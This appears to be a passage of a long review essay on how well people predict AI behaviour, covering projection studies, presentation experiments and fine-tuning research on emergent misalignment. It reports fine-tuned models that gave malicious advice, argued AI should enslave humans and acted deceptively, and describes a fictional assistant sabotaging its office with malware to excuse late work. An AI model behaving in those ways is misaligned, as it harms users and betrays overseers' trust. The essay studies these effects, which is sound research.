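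Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its true accuracy was the same whichever conversations they had seen. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference to projection, because Dewey doesn't measure similarity as people do, and an absurd match doesn't necessarily mean that its other matches are bad. But they didn't test whether chatbots that make absurd mistakes are usually less accurate than others. If they are, a parent who doesn't know how Dewey works would be right to lower their estimate of its accuracy. Both assumptions seem to be involved, since parents judged the mistake by how a person might misunderstand, then applied that judgement to every other question about parenting.

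### Choices with no right answer

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) has the best evidence of these studies about how models behave. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States faced nine economic problems with real money at stake. The problems covered betting, waiting for a larger payment, giving money to a stranger, and games in which the outcome depends on what others do. Participants first made their own choices, then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user. They earned a bonus if their prediction was within 10% of that average.

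They saw the instructions that the chatbot had received but none of its choices. The chatbot was GPT-4o, although participants didn't know which model it was. These are some of the results:

| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet some of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
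| Bet some of 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Give some of 100 tokens to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Cooperate in a game where each player earns more by not cooperating | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues describe this with a formula for what someone expects of the chatbot:

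prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (chatbot's choice − average human choice)

The parameter *r* measures how much of the difference between the chatbot and people forecasters anticipate. If *r* is 1, forecasters on average predict the chatbot correctly, and if *r* is 0, they expect it to choose as the average person would. A lower *r* therefore means stronger anthropomorphic projection, which is predicting that an AI will do what people in general would do. The parameter ρ measures self-projection, which is predicting that an AI will do what the forecaster would do. It is 0 when a forecaster's own choice doesn't influence their prediction.

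In the problem about giving to a stranger, GPT-4o gave 21.7 tokens more than the average person. People's average prediction was 4.4 tokens above the human average, so *r* is 4.4 / 21.7, or 0.20. The estimate of ρ is 0.35, so someone who gave 10 tokens more than another participant typically made a prediction for the chatbot that was 3.5 tokens higher.

Across the nine problems, *r* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and ρ from 0.15 to 0.49. They measure separate errors. Their sum ranged from 0.28 to 0.60, but it would have been 1 if people had simply mixed their own choice with an accurate idea of GPT-4o's.

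Participants could have remembered their own choices and repeated them as predictions. To check for this, He and colleagues also asked them to predict how much the chatbot would give from 200 tokens, a problem the participants had not faced themselves. Those who had been more generous in the other giving problems expected the chatbot to give more. Their choices in the betting problems explained much less of the variation in these predictions. People therefore seem to project a specific preference, such as generosity, and not just repeat a number.

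#### Predicting people and predicting GPT-4o

In September 2025, another 300 people did the same tasks but predicted other people's choices. They projected their own choices about as strongly as the people predicting GPT-4o did. On average, the estimate of ρ for GPT-4o was 0.87 times the estimate for people. But the average predictions about people were much more accurate. For instance, participants expected a cooperation rate of 56%, and the actual rate was 55%.

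The formula shows why the same habit can be harmless when people predict other people and harmful when they predict GPT-4o. When a large group predicts people's choices, generous members guess too high and selfish members too low, so their errors cancel out and the average prediction ends up near the average human choice. When the same group predicts GPT-4o's choices, the average prediction still ends up near the average human choice, which differs from what GPT-4o chose.

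Participants used AI tools two days a week on average, and He and colleagues found no evidence that those with more AI experience predicted more accurately or projected themselves much less. Perhaps ordinary use doesn't teach people about such choices. People who use a chatbot to write emails don't find out how it would bet, and even if they ask it for one bet, they don't see the average of thousands.

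The study gives strong evidence that seeing a model as humanlike leads to prediction errors, but it can't test the effect of seeing it as one agent. Participants had seen none of GPT-4o's choices, so they couldn't wrongly generalize from one problem to another. The choices do show how such a prediction could fail. GPT-4o staked 12% of its tokens on the less favourable bet and 62% on the more favourable one, while people staked 32% and 46%. It would therefore have seemed more cautious than people to someone who saw only the first bet, and bolder to someone who saw only the second. Someone who saw its gifts might have thought it generous and expected it to cooperate, which it rarely did.

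Some errors may also have causes other than a belief that AI resembles people. The chatbot was told that it was helping a busy user, so participants may have expected it to choose what users would want. GPT-4o also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and it might have chosen differently if it could have worked through the problem first.

#### Delegating too much

He and colleagues use their formula to show how a bad forecast can make an improvement in AI harmful. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the best one for them. If they act out of habit, without studying the problem, their average loss is 1. A chatbot is always 2.1 units off, so the actual loss from using it is 4.41. A user with an *r* of 0.5 thinks it is only 1.05 units off and expects a loss of 1.10, which is still more than 1, so they don't use it.

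If the chatbot improves and is only 1.9 units off, the user expects a loss of 0.90 and lets it decide, unless studying the problem would lead to a smaller loss. The actual loss from letting it decide is 3.61, so this user is worse off with the improved chatbot than with the earlier one. A user who expected the full error would have used neither version.

Self-projection also encourages people to delegate too much, because they expect the chatbot to share their tastes. People with very unusual tastes may be safer than those with moderately unusual tastes, who may wrongly think the chatbot will suit them, because they can tell it won't even though they also project their tastes onto it.

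Personalised agents could reduce the problem, but users still have to judge how well an agent represents them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped develop agents to express their preferences, then judged how well the agents matched them. They based this judgement on the development interview, and by the end of it most had seen their agent give well-matched answers. They did not see the results of a separate check against a survey, in which agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed and the agent's user shared the common view. A user who has seen an agent do well on such questions has learned little about how it will handle the views they don't share with most people.

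### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people recruited online to each write a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to their chatbot, participants predicted where it would fall, from 0 to 10, on eight scales, such as from sycophantic to honest. The researchers treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits. They left out toxicity, which never registered in their measurements, and compared predictions with measurements for the other 15.

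Predictions differed significantly from the measurements for 11 of the 15 traits. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny, and less sycophantic and less serious, than the measurements showed. Karny and colleagues conclude that people are too optimistic about how their instructions will turn out.

However, they measured the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, before it had written a reply, rather than how the chatbots behaved. To find a direction for empathy, for example, they had the model respond under instructions to be compassionate and under instructions to be detached, then took the difference in average activity between the two. They then measured how far the activity at the end of a participant's prompt pointed in that direction.

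To check the method, they wrote prompts that asked for each trait at five different strengths. The requested strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (inventing false information). The claim that participants expected too much truthfulness therefore depends on the hallucination score, which was the least reliable measurement.

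The size of the errors is also hard to interpret, because participants and researchers didn't use the same units. The researchers set the top of each scale using prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. A participant who gave a chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy may only have meant that it would be very kind. Predictions of which chatbots would have more of a trait are easier to assess, and participants did reasonably well at these. Their predictions correlated with the measurements for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

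The study can't show whether participants saw the chatbot as too unified, because the form allowed only one rating on each scale. Someone who expected a chatbot to be honest about facts but flattering about the user's plans couldn't say so. Participants also didn't predict how the chatbot would behave in different conversations. Any mistakes they made may simply come from assuming that a chatbot's instructions will have their intended effect.

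Half of the participants saw a chart of the measurements before they started chatting. They trusted their chatbot more than the other participants did (5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1), but they didn't feel better able to predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups designed similar chatbots. One participant noticed a useful warning in the chart, which suggested that the chatbot gave little priority to honesty although the prompt had asked for it. The chatbot then gave false information. Scoring participants' predictions against the conversations could show how often such warnings are right.

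### Whether a model's explanations help

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its next answer. Hong and Roth showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The researchers compared the predictions with GPT-4's actual answers, using 100 predictions for each of seven ways of altering a question.

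| How the question changed | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different quantity | Whether all birds fly, then whether some do | 82% | 84% |
| A more specific or general term | Whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| An added fact | Whether an animal is a good pet, then whether it is if it's a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
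| A reversed assumption | Whether the king of France visited Berlin, then whether a president would have if France had no king | 36% | 40% |
| A new version written by a language model (average of three models) | Various | 53% | 53% |

The explanations made participants feel that they understood GPT-4 much better, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their overall accuracy in predicting its behavior rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. With so few participants, that gain could easily be due to chance.

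This experiment comes closer than the others to showing the effect of assuming that a model is one agent. Many participants guessed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again, which was usually right when the question changed only slightly. When the new question reversed an assumption, participants did worse than chance. They either extended the evidence from one case too far or couldn't tell how the change would matter.

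Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes they persuaded participants without making their predictions more accurate. One participant correctly predicted GPT-4's answer, then read an explanation in which GPT-4 compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and switched to a wrong prediction.

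Hong and Roth also asked language models to make the predictions. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, averaged across explanations from three models. A developer who tested explanations only on other models would therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

Asking a model how it will behave may not solve the problem either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines how well models can predict their own behavior, for instance by asking them in which of two situations they would be more likely to take a certain action. According to its full title, what language models say about themselves is generic. A general description of how an assistant behaves could fit many models equally well, so it is a poor guide to when one of them will behave differently.

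### Older models and newer ones

All these experiments used models that are now old. Even Hong and Roth's 2026 study tested people's predictions of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Current models answer school maths problems almost perfectly, so the predictions Dreyfuss and Raux's participants made would now be wrong in a different way, slightly too pessimistic about the easy problems and far too pessimistic about the hard ones.

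He and colleagues have called for replications with newer models. They expect anthropomorphic projection to depend on the model, since future models' choices may be closer to what people expect. They think self-projection will last longer. If two people with opposite tastes each expect a model to share their own, at least one will be wrong, however good the model is.

Newer models may also be easier to predict from one setting to another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a statistical procedure, rather than a person, could infer a model's beliefs from some of its responses and use them to predict its decisions. For less capable models, the procedure's accuracy fell significantly when the kind of instruction or the subject was unfamiliar. More capable models were more coherent across settings, so predicting them required less information about each one.

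This result concerns decisions such as whether to accept a bet at given odds, and people may not use the extra coherence as well as a statistical procedure does. But if newer models are also more coherent in conduct such as cheating, someone who pools evidence from different contexts will make smaller errors in predicting them than they would have made with GPT-4.

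## Experiments that change how an AI is presented

People who predicted GPT-4o's choices badly may have seen it as humanlike, or may just have known little about it. To find out whether a belief about an AI causes bad predictions, researchers have to change the belief without changing the AI, and they can only do this through what people see or read. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish giving a system human features, such as a name or a voice, from seeing it as human. A designer can add these features without causing people to see the system as human. Similarly, presenting an AI as one character doesn't guarantee that people will see it that way.

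### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the question. They had people delegate school maths problems to either an AI or a human. For some participants, the AI was presented as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo, sample answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them, and instructions that described it with active verbs. For others, the same AI was presented as a "black box" and described with passive verbs and without reference to a human being.

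People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants saw a few examples and estimated these success rates. They then worked through 30 problems of each colour in random order. Each time, they chose the AI or a random person, saw whether their choice had succeeded, and earned three cents if it had. Finally, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour, for a bonus of up to $2. Choosing people for blue and the AI for green was best, with an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would yield 13.2, and using people for everything would yield 10.1.

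Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that many participants will miss the best choice even after seeing plenty of results. Suppose someone believes that the AI has one general level of ability and struggles with the same problems people do. They see it solve 66% of the green problems, which most people fail, and conclude that it is much more capable than people. They infer that it must also be better at the blue problems, so they start giving it those too.

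They now see it solve only 66% of the blue problems. The natural conclusion is that the AI is better than people at one kind of problem and worse at the other, but their belief rules this out, so they have to settle on the single level of ability that best fits the results. In the logistic model often used to score school tests, an AI at that level solves about 90% of blue problems and 42% of green ones. Both figures are far from the AI's true rates, but both are above the human rates, so this person keeps using the AI for everything.

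Economists call such a resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The person's choice is best given their belief, and the belief fits the results of that choice as well as any belief they are willing to consider. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that using the AI for only one kind of problem can never be an equilibrium for someone who fully holds this belief. Not using it at all can always be one, because someone who never tries the AI sees no results that could change their mind.

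Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to weaken the belief and so reduce all-or-nothing choices. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered two predictions in advance: fewer people would use the black box for everything, and more would make the best choice. Among the first 309 participants, only the first prediction held. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people because they didn't have to solve the problems themselves. They repeated the experiment with 117 new participants and labelled the blue problems "grade school" and the green ones "high school".

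This time both predictions held. Fewer people used the AI for everything with the black box than with Morgan (15% versus 34%), and more made the best choice (73% versus 55%). The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 35 percentage points for using the AI for everything, and from 1 to 35 for making the best choice. The first difference is better supported because it appeared in both samples.

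### What the new presentation changed

Dreyfuss and Raux also report what participants believed before and after the 60 problems:

| Average estimate of success | With Morgan | With the black box | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on easy problems, before | 89% | 75% | 66% |
| AI on hard problems, before | 79% | 63% | 66% |
| AI on easy problems, after | 71% | 61% | 66% |
| AI on hard problems, after | 70% | 65% | 66% |
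| People on easy problems, after | 72% | 69% | 78% |
| People on hard problems, after | 48% | 42% | 23% |

Better choices were more common with the black box, but the average forecasts were hardly more accurate. By the end, participants overestimated Morgan by about 5 points on easy problems and 4 on hard ones. They underestimated the black box by 5 points on easy problems and 1 on hard ones.

Lower expectations of the AI could explain the better choices more simply, without any change in how unified or humanlike it seemed. On average, participants ended up thinking that Morgan and people were about equally good at easy problems, so they had almost no reason to prefer one over the other. They thought the black box was 8 points worse than people, which made the right choice easier. The difference in using the AI for everything remained at about 20 points when Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for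 participants' initial estimates, but they don't report the same check for the final estimates.

Sixty rounds also provide little evidence about small differences in success rates. The average participant gave Morgan 14 of the easy problems and a person the other 16. With so few problems, the measured difference between the two success rates would typically be off by about 16 points by chance alone, and the true difference was 12. Even a participant with no false beliefs about AI could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Morgan was better at the easy problems. The 43-point difference on hard problems was much easier to notice.

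One result suggests that the black box changed how unified the AI seemed. In the larger sample, a participant who rated Morgan 10 points higher than someone else did on easy problems typically rated it 4.5 points higher on hard ones too, compared with 1.5 points for the black box. After the 60 problems, the figures were 2.6 for Morgan and 0.7 for the black box, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

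Dreyfuss and Raux take this as evidence that people relied less on human difficulty when judging the black box. But before the 60 problems, participants expected the black box to do 12 points better on easy problems than on hard ones, compared with 10 points for Morgan, so they seem to have relied on human difficulty about equally in both cases. If they had stopped relying on it but still assumed one general ability, the problems would have seemed equally hard for the AI, and their estimates for the two colours should have moved together more closely. The weaker link fits better with people doubting that the AI had one general ability. They may also have been less sure what to think of a black box and answered more haphazardly.

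The name, logo, typing effect and verbs also all changed together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Raux's registration mentions black-box participants who might "suspect the black box to be an AI", which implies that nobody had told them it was one. They may have learned from its results with a more open mind simply because they weren't applying their opinions of chatbots. If so, a company would struggle to get the same effect with a chatbot it sells, because it can't easily hide what the product is.

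Raux planned to run a mirror-image experiment if time and money allowed. It could help tell the explanations apart. Both kinds of problem would be much easier for people, and the theory predicts that more participants would then refuse to use Morgan for anything than would refuse the black box. If Morgan's name and manner only raise people's expectations, fewer should refuse Morgan than the black box.

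The experiment used the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 solved about 95% of the larger set of maths problems from which the experiment drew. With an AI that good, people would have done best to use it for everything, and those who assumed it had one general ability would have chosen correctly. The experiment shows this assumption leading to worse choices only where an AI's abilities are uneven.

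### From one AI to the rest

The participants who met Morgan judged one AI on two kinds of task. Other experiments test for spillover, which is when a judgement about one AI spreads to other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had 720 people read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software in the approved way. Some participants read that the assistant was a chatbot, and others that it was human.

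Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do good and bad things, such as "do something illegal even if an authority figure told them not to". They also rated either chatbot assistants in general or human assistants in general on the same items.

A second study used 684 people and called the assistant Ezal, a name that earlier participants had found neither very human nor very machine-like. This time everyone rated both AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how much higher the ratings for bad behaviour were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the assistant had sabotaged its work:

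| Assistant in the story | Effect on ratings of the assistant | Group rated | Effect on ratings of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 |
| Unnamed human | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 |

The spillover to AIs was substantial in both studies. In the study without names, the assistant's conduct explained about 13% of the variation in group ratings that remained after accounting for other factors, and the difference between chatbots and humans was not statistically significant. In the study of Ezal, people condemned the human at least as strongly as the AI but barely lowered their opinion of humanity.

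The results for the unnamed assistants look similar to what Crawford and colleagues found for tight-knit groups. People judged the chatbot less harshly than the human, but judged its group at least as harshly. This would make sense if they saw a chatbot mainly as an example of chatbots.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found a similar difference for mistakes in public services, such as the allocation of benefits. Across 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, people generalised an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's. Longoni and colleagues argue that this is because people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are.

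Manoli and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own results but acknowledge that they didn't test it. They didn't ask participants how alike AIs seemed, so homogeneity is only an inference. The two studies also differed in that Ezal had a name, the group was much broader, and participants compared AIs with humans. Any of these differences could explain why the spillover to humans disappeared. Homogeneity also isn't quite the same as unity, since people can see two coins as nearly identical without thinking of them as one thing.

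The same pattern could arise because people are more familiar with humans than with AIs. Suppose someone's opinion of AIs rests on the equivalent of 10 cases, one of them bad. Another bad case raises the rate from 10% to 18%. If their opinion of people rests on 1,000 cases, 100 of them bad, another bad case raises it only from 10% to 10.1%. Both updates would be sensible, and neither requires believing that AIs are all alike. Participants who read about the harmless Ezal rated humans in general at 4.05 for bad behaviour and AIs in general at 2.51, so they already expected a fair amount of misconduct from people.

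It is also unclear whether the spillover was a mistake. Ezal doesn't exist, so there is no true rate of misconduct to compare the ratings with. Real AI products often run on the same underlying model, and a fault in that model can affect all of them. One product's misconduct is therefore some reason to distrust another built on the same model, but less reason to distrust one built on a different model. An experimenter could test whether people make this distinction by showing them one product's real record and asking them to predict the behavior of products built on the same model and on different models.

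### Changing the words or changing the message

Many critics of AI coverage object to phrases such as "the model thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such phrases change how people see AI. Their 815 participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The texts were about either language models or systems that recommend films and products, and each came in a humanlike and a plainer version. One humanlike text, for example, described "how they think and make the decisions they do" as something nobody fully understands, and its plainer version referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

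The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with and without an effect, and so can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including views on who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether humans will lose control of it. The remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The results for language models alone were less clear, with seven measures favouring no effect, five inconclusive and one weakly favouring an effect.

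Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, and they had less confidence in safety testing. The first result is more convincing because participants answered the same question before and after reading, whereas the questions about safety testing changed, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. One reading session was evidently enough to change some opinions, which makes the lack of an effect from humanlike wording more informative.

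Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, also found no effect in a study of 529 people, who rated the models' mental capacities similarly whether news stories described language models in humanlike or computational terms. On average, people credited ChatGPT with more capacity for thinking than infants, animals or robots, but less than adults.

Videos had a clearer effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. A fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those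 who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a study of 604 people nine months later found the same result.

The videos may have worked where the news stories and articles didn't because the videos changed the message as well as the wording. The companion video described language models as potential social partners with intentions, while the machine video explained how the models generate text. Hou and colleagues also suspect that people respond more to what a text claims than to its style.

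The later study by Chen and colleagues also measured how much people relied on a language model's answers to factual questions. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. People who rely on an answer are in a sense predicting that it is probably right, but spotting a contradiction is easier than predicting what the model will do under a different system prompt. And because a machine is also a single thing, the video didn't present the model as any less unified.

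### Attributions, predictions and the missing experiment

Someone can think that a chatbot has intentions without expecting it to behave the same way everywhere, so ratings of its mind don't reveal what they would forecast. These experiments measured a mixture of attributions, attitudes and predictions:

| Experiment | Attributions and attitudes | Predictions | Can the predictions be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
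| Dreyfuss and Raux | None of the main results | Success on easy and hard problems | Yes |
| Manoli and colleagues | Whether AIs deserve moral concern | How likely AIs are to act well or badly | No, the assistant was fictional |
| Hou and colleagues | Blame for harm, effect on society | Loss of control, AI matching doctors and teachers | Not yet |
| Stone | Capacity for thought and experience | None | No |
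| Chen and colleagues | 40 mental capacities, trust | Whether to rely on an answer | Yes, for single answers |

No published experiment appears to have described the same model to some forecasters as one character and to others as a source of many personas, and then scored their predictions of how it would behave. The experiment with Morgan comes closest, but it varied how humanlike the AI seemed and measured competence.

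An experimenter could run the direct test outlined earlier by adapting the method that Susskind and colleagues used with their sixteen acts. Everyone would read the same real transcripts from one model running under several system prompts. Half would be told that the transcripts came from one AI, and half that they came from several personas the model had taken on, both of which are true. Within each half, some people would see a name and a humanlike style, and the others a plain label, to separate the effect of unity from the effect of human-likeness. Everyone would make forecasts and say how unified the model had seemed.

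Such a study would need to be much larger than the one with 117 people. It would need about 76 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 34% versus 15%, and about 350 per group for a difference half as large.

People who read about a model as many personas also learn that its behavior can change. If they predict its behavior better, that fact may have helped them more than the idea of many characters did. To test this, experimenters could describe the model to another group as a single character whose behavior differs between settings. If this group predicted just as well, evaluators could keep thinking of a model as one agent, as long as they remembered that its behavior varies.

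## Whether training in one setting changes conduct in others

Researchers can also test the single-character view without asking anyone for a forecast. They train a model to behave differently on one narrow task, then check how it behaves on tasks it wasn't trained on. The change should show up elsewhere if the model has something like one character, but be limited to the trained task and similar ones if its behaviours are separate habits.

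Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, and they need to predict what else will change in its behavior.

### Insecure code

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary programming help and the Assistant wrote code with a security hole and did not mention it. They had removed all comments from the code and filtered out anything that explicitly referred to security.

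The fine-tuned model then sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It argued that AI should enslave humans, gave users malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on the same code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code and gave a harmless reason, such as a class on computer security. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code can't be the whole cause. The motives that the Assistant's answers implied seem to have mattered.

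A version of the work later appeared in Nature as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published with the referees' reports and the replies. The reports and replies describe another dataset, in which the Assistant only continued lists of numbers, often choosing ones with sinister associations. Training on this dataset also caused misalignment, but training on numbers that GPT-4o had produced without a system prompt, or with a harmless one, did not.

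### What researchers expected

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. When they asked a model trained to write insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. They told Nature's referees that experienced researchers found the result surprising. One referee agreed, because writing insecure code and hating humanity seem so different.

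These experts apparently expected too little to carry over from one setting to another, whereas the single-character view is usually blamed for making people expect too much. Someone who thought of the model as a person might have predicted better here, because a programmer who secretly leaves security holes in other people's software probably can't be trusted with their health or money either.

However, surprise indicates only the direction of a forecasting error, not its size. A researcher who had given the result a 10% chance and one who had given it 0.1% might both call it surprising, although the second forecast was much worse. Researchers also have some reason to stress how surprising their own findings are.

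Another referee was not surprised, because earlier work had found that a single pattern of activity in a network largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If narrow training disturbs that pattern, the referee argued, we should expect effects in every domain. Betley and colleagues replied that their models gave harmful answers even to harmless requests, which is different from failing to refuse harmful ones. They had also trained "jailbroken" models, which comply with harmful requests, and these behaved quite differently from the insecure-code models.

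The reply is convincing on that point. In one test, a model completed a web page for a bored visitor and wrote that the visitor had a 66% chance of dying within the next 100 hours. Merely ceasing to refuse requests would not explain this output. But the referee's broader point still holds. People can expect training in one setting to change conduct in many others because they know that a network reuses the same machinery in many contexts, without thinking of the model as a character.

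### The explanation from character

In the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious and a 99% chance of being well-meaning. A malicious programmer leaves a hidden security hole in half of their programs, and a well-meaning one does so in 5%. Each insecure program in the training data multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After one program the chance of malice is 9%, after two it is 50%, and after three it is 91%.

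Now suppose the user asks for insecure code for a class. Both programmers would write it, so the answer is no evidence of which one is writing. The chance of malice is still 1% after 6,000 such programs, which fits the control experiment.

Inoculation prompting is based on the same reasoning. Developers who can't remove some bad behaviour from their training data add an instruction that asks for it, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. If the explanation from character is right, the behaviour should then look like obedience, and training on it should change the model's conduct elsewhere very little. The control experiment in effect tested this prediction, and the prediction held.

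The logic should also work in reverse, since good behaviour reveals more about someone when they have been told to behave badly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that training on examples of very good conduct reduced misconduct more when a system prompt before the examples told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals.

These comparisons partly answer the complaint, described earlier, that persona theorists could have explained emergent misalignment whatever the result. The main experiment and the control used the same code but produced different results. An explanation that fit every possible result would give us no reason to worry about one model more than the other.

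These results don't rule out every alternative. One of Nature's referees thought that the harmless reasons in the control might be strong cues, so that the model behaved badly only when they were present. The model would then have learned to write bad code when someone mentions a class, without making any judgement about motives. An experimenter could test this by mentioning a security class in the unrelated test questions. Some misalignment should reappear if the model had only learned to associate bad conduct with the cue, but none should if it had learned that the Assistant is a well-meaning teacher.

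*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier training in good behaviour. That loss could explain the misbehaviour without a new character. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be necessary, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in models that had only been pre-trained and had no such training to lose. According to their reply to the referees, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found it in versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training, and the effect was stronger in that version of o3-mini than in the ordinary one.

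Wang and colleagues also examined patterns of activity inside the network. The five that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment included one for a "toxic persona", several for sarcasm, and one for descriptions of what not to do. Some of these sound like character traits, but others sound more like a kind of text, such as satire that gives terrible advice on purpose. A model that has learned to write satire has not necessarily acquired a malicious character.

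### How often the affected models misbehave

The referees' main statistical objection was about the size of the effect. Betley and colleagues relied mostly on eight questions, and wrote 48 more in advance to check that the effect didn't depend on those eight. On the 48 questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most about 3% of the time. One referee also noted that the tests used a temperature of 1, which makes the model's choice of words fairly random.

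Betley and colleagues also tested GPT-4o at lower temperatures and found that the misalignment persisted, with no clear trend. They argued that the exact rate matters less than whether the effect exists, since an assistant that tells people to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few per cent of the time. That is a fair reason to worry about the model, but forecasting its behaviour still requires knowing the rate.

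Later experiments found much higher rates. Chua and colleagues, whose results appear in the reply to the referees, trained two models on subtly harmful advice in one field at a time:

| Field of the harmful advice | Misaligned answers from Qwen3-32B | Misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% | 48% |
| Law | 5% | 40% |
| Security | 14% | 51% |

GPT-4.1 also reached 48% after training on insecure code. Turner and colleagues got rates of up to 40% from smaller open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. The effect is therefore not limited to GPT-4o, despite the weak results in the original open models, but its rate clearly depends on both the model and the training data.

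Even so, GPT-4.1 gave acceptable answers about half the time. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation from character. In the worked example, three insecure programs made malice 91% likely, so 6,000 should leave no doubt, and the model should write as the malicious programmer in every conversation.

Training in one setting may give a model a malicious character that carries over to others but often gives normal answers, as a real saboteur would. Alternatively, training may leave several personas available. Betley and colleagues suggested to the referees that each request activates many personas, some misaligned, and that chance decides which one answers, but they called this an intuition rather than a rigorous explanation.

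If each persona lasts for a whole conversation, like the careless Assistant in the earlier example, malicious answers should cluster in some conversations. If each answer is independently random, malicious answers should be scattered across all conversations. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases by asking only one question per conversation, and would have to ask several.

Context also changes the rates a great deal. In models that had only been pre-trained, Betley and colleagues compared two ways of labelling the speakers in a conversation:

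| Code used in training | Misaligned answers when the model is "User_2" | Misaligned answers when the model is "Assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Insecure | 5.6% | 58.2% |

With the label "Assistant", the rate of misalignment was 56 percentage points higher after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, compared with only 4 points higher with the label "User_2". The bad conduct spread beyond code, but mostly to the Assistant role. If the training examples also used the label "Assistant", part of the difference could arise because prompts with that label resembled them more closely. Other inputs that resembled the training data, including requests to answer in Python, also produced more misalignment.

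This table shows why carry-over and consistency are different. The two roles differed by 1 point after training on secure code, so a forecaster could safely have pooled them, but they differed by 53 points after training on insecure code. A forecaster who expected the insecure code training to affect only code would have been badly wrong about the Assistant, and one who expected the same rate in both roles would have been badly wrong about at least one of them.

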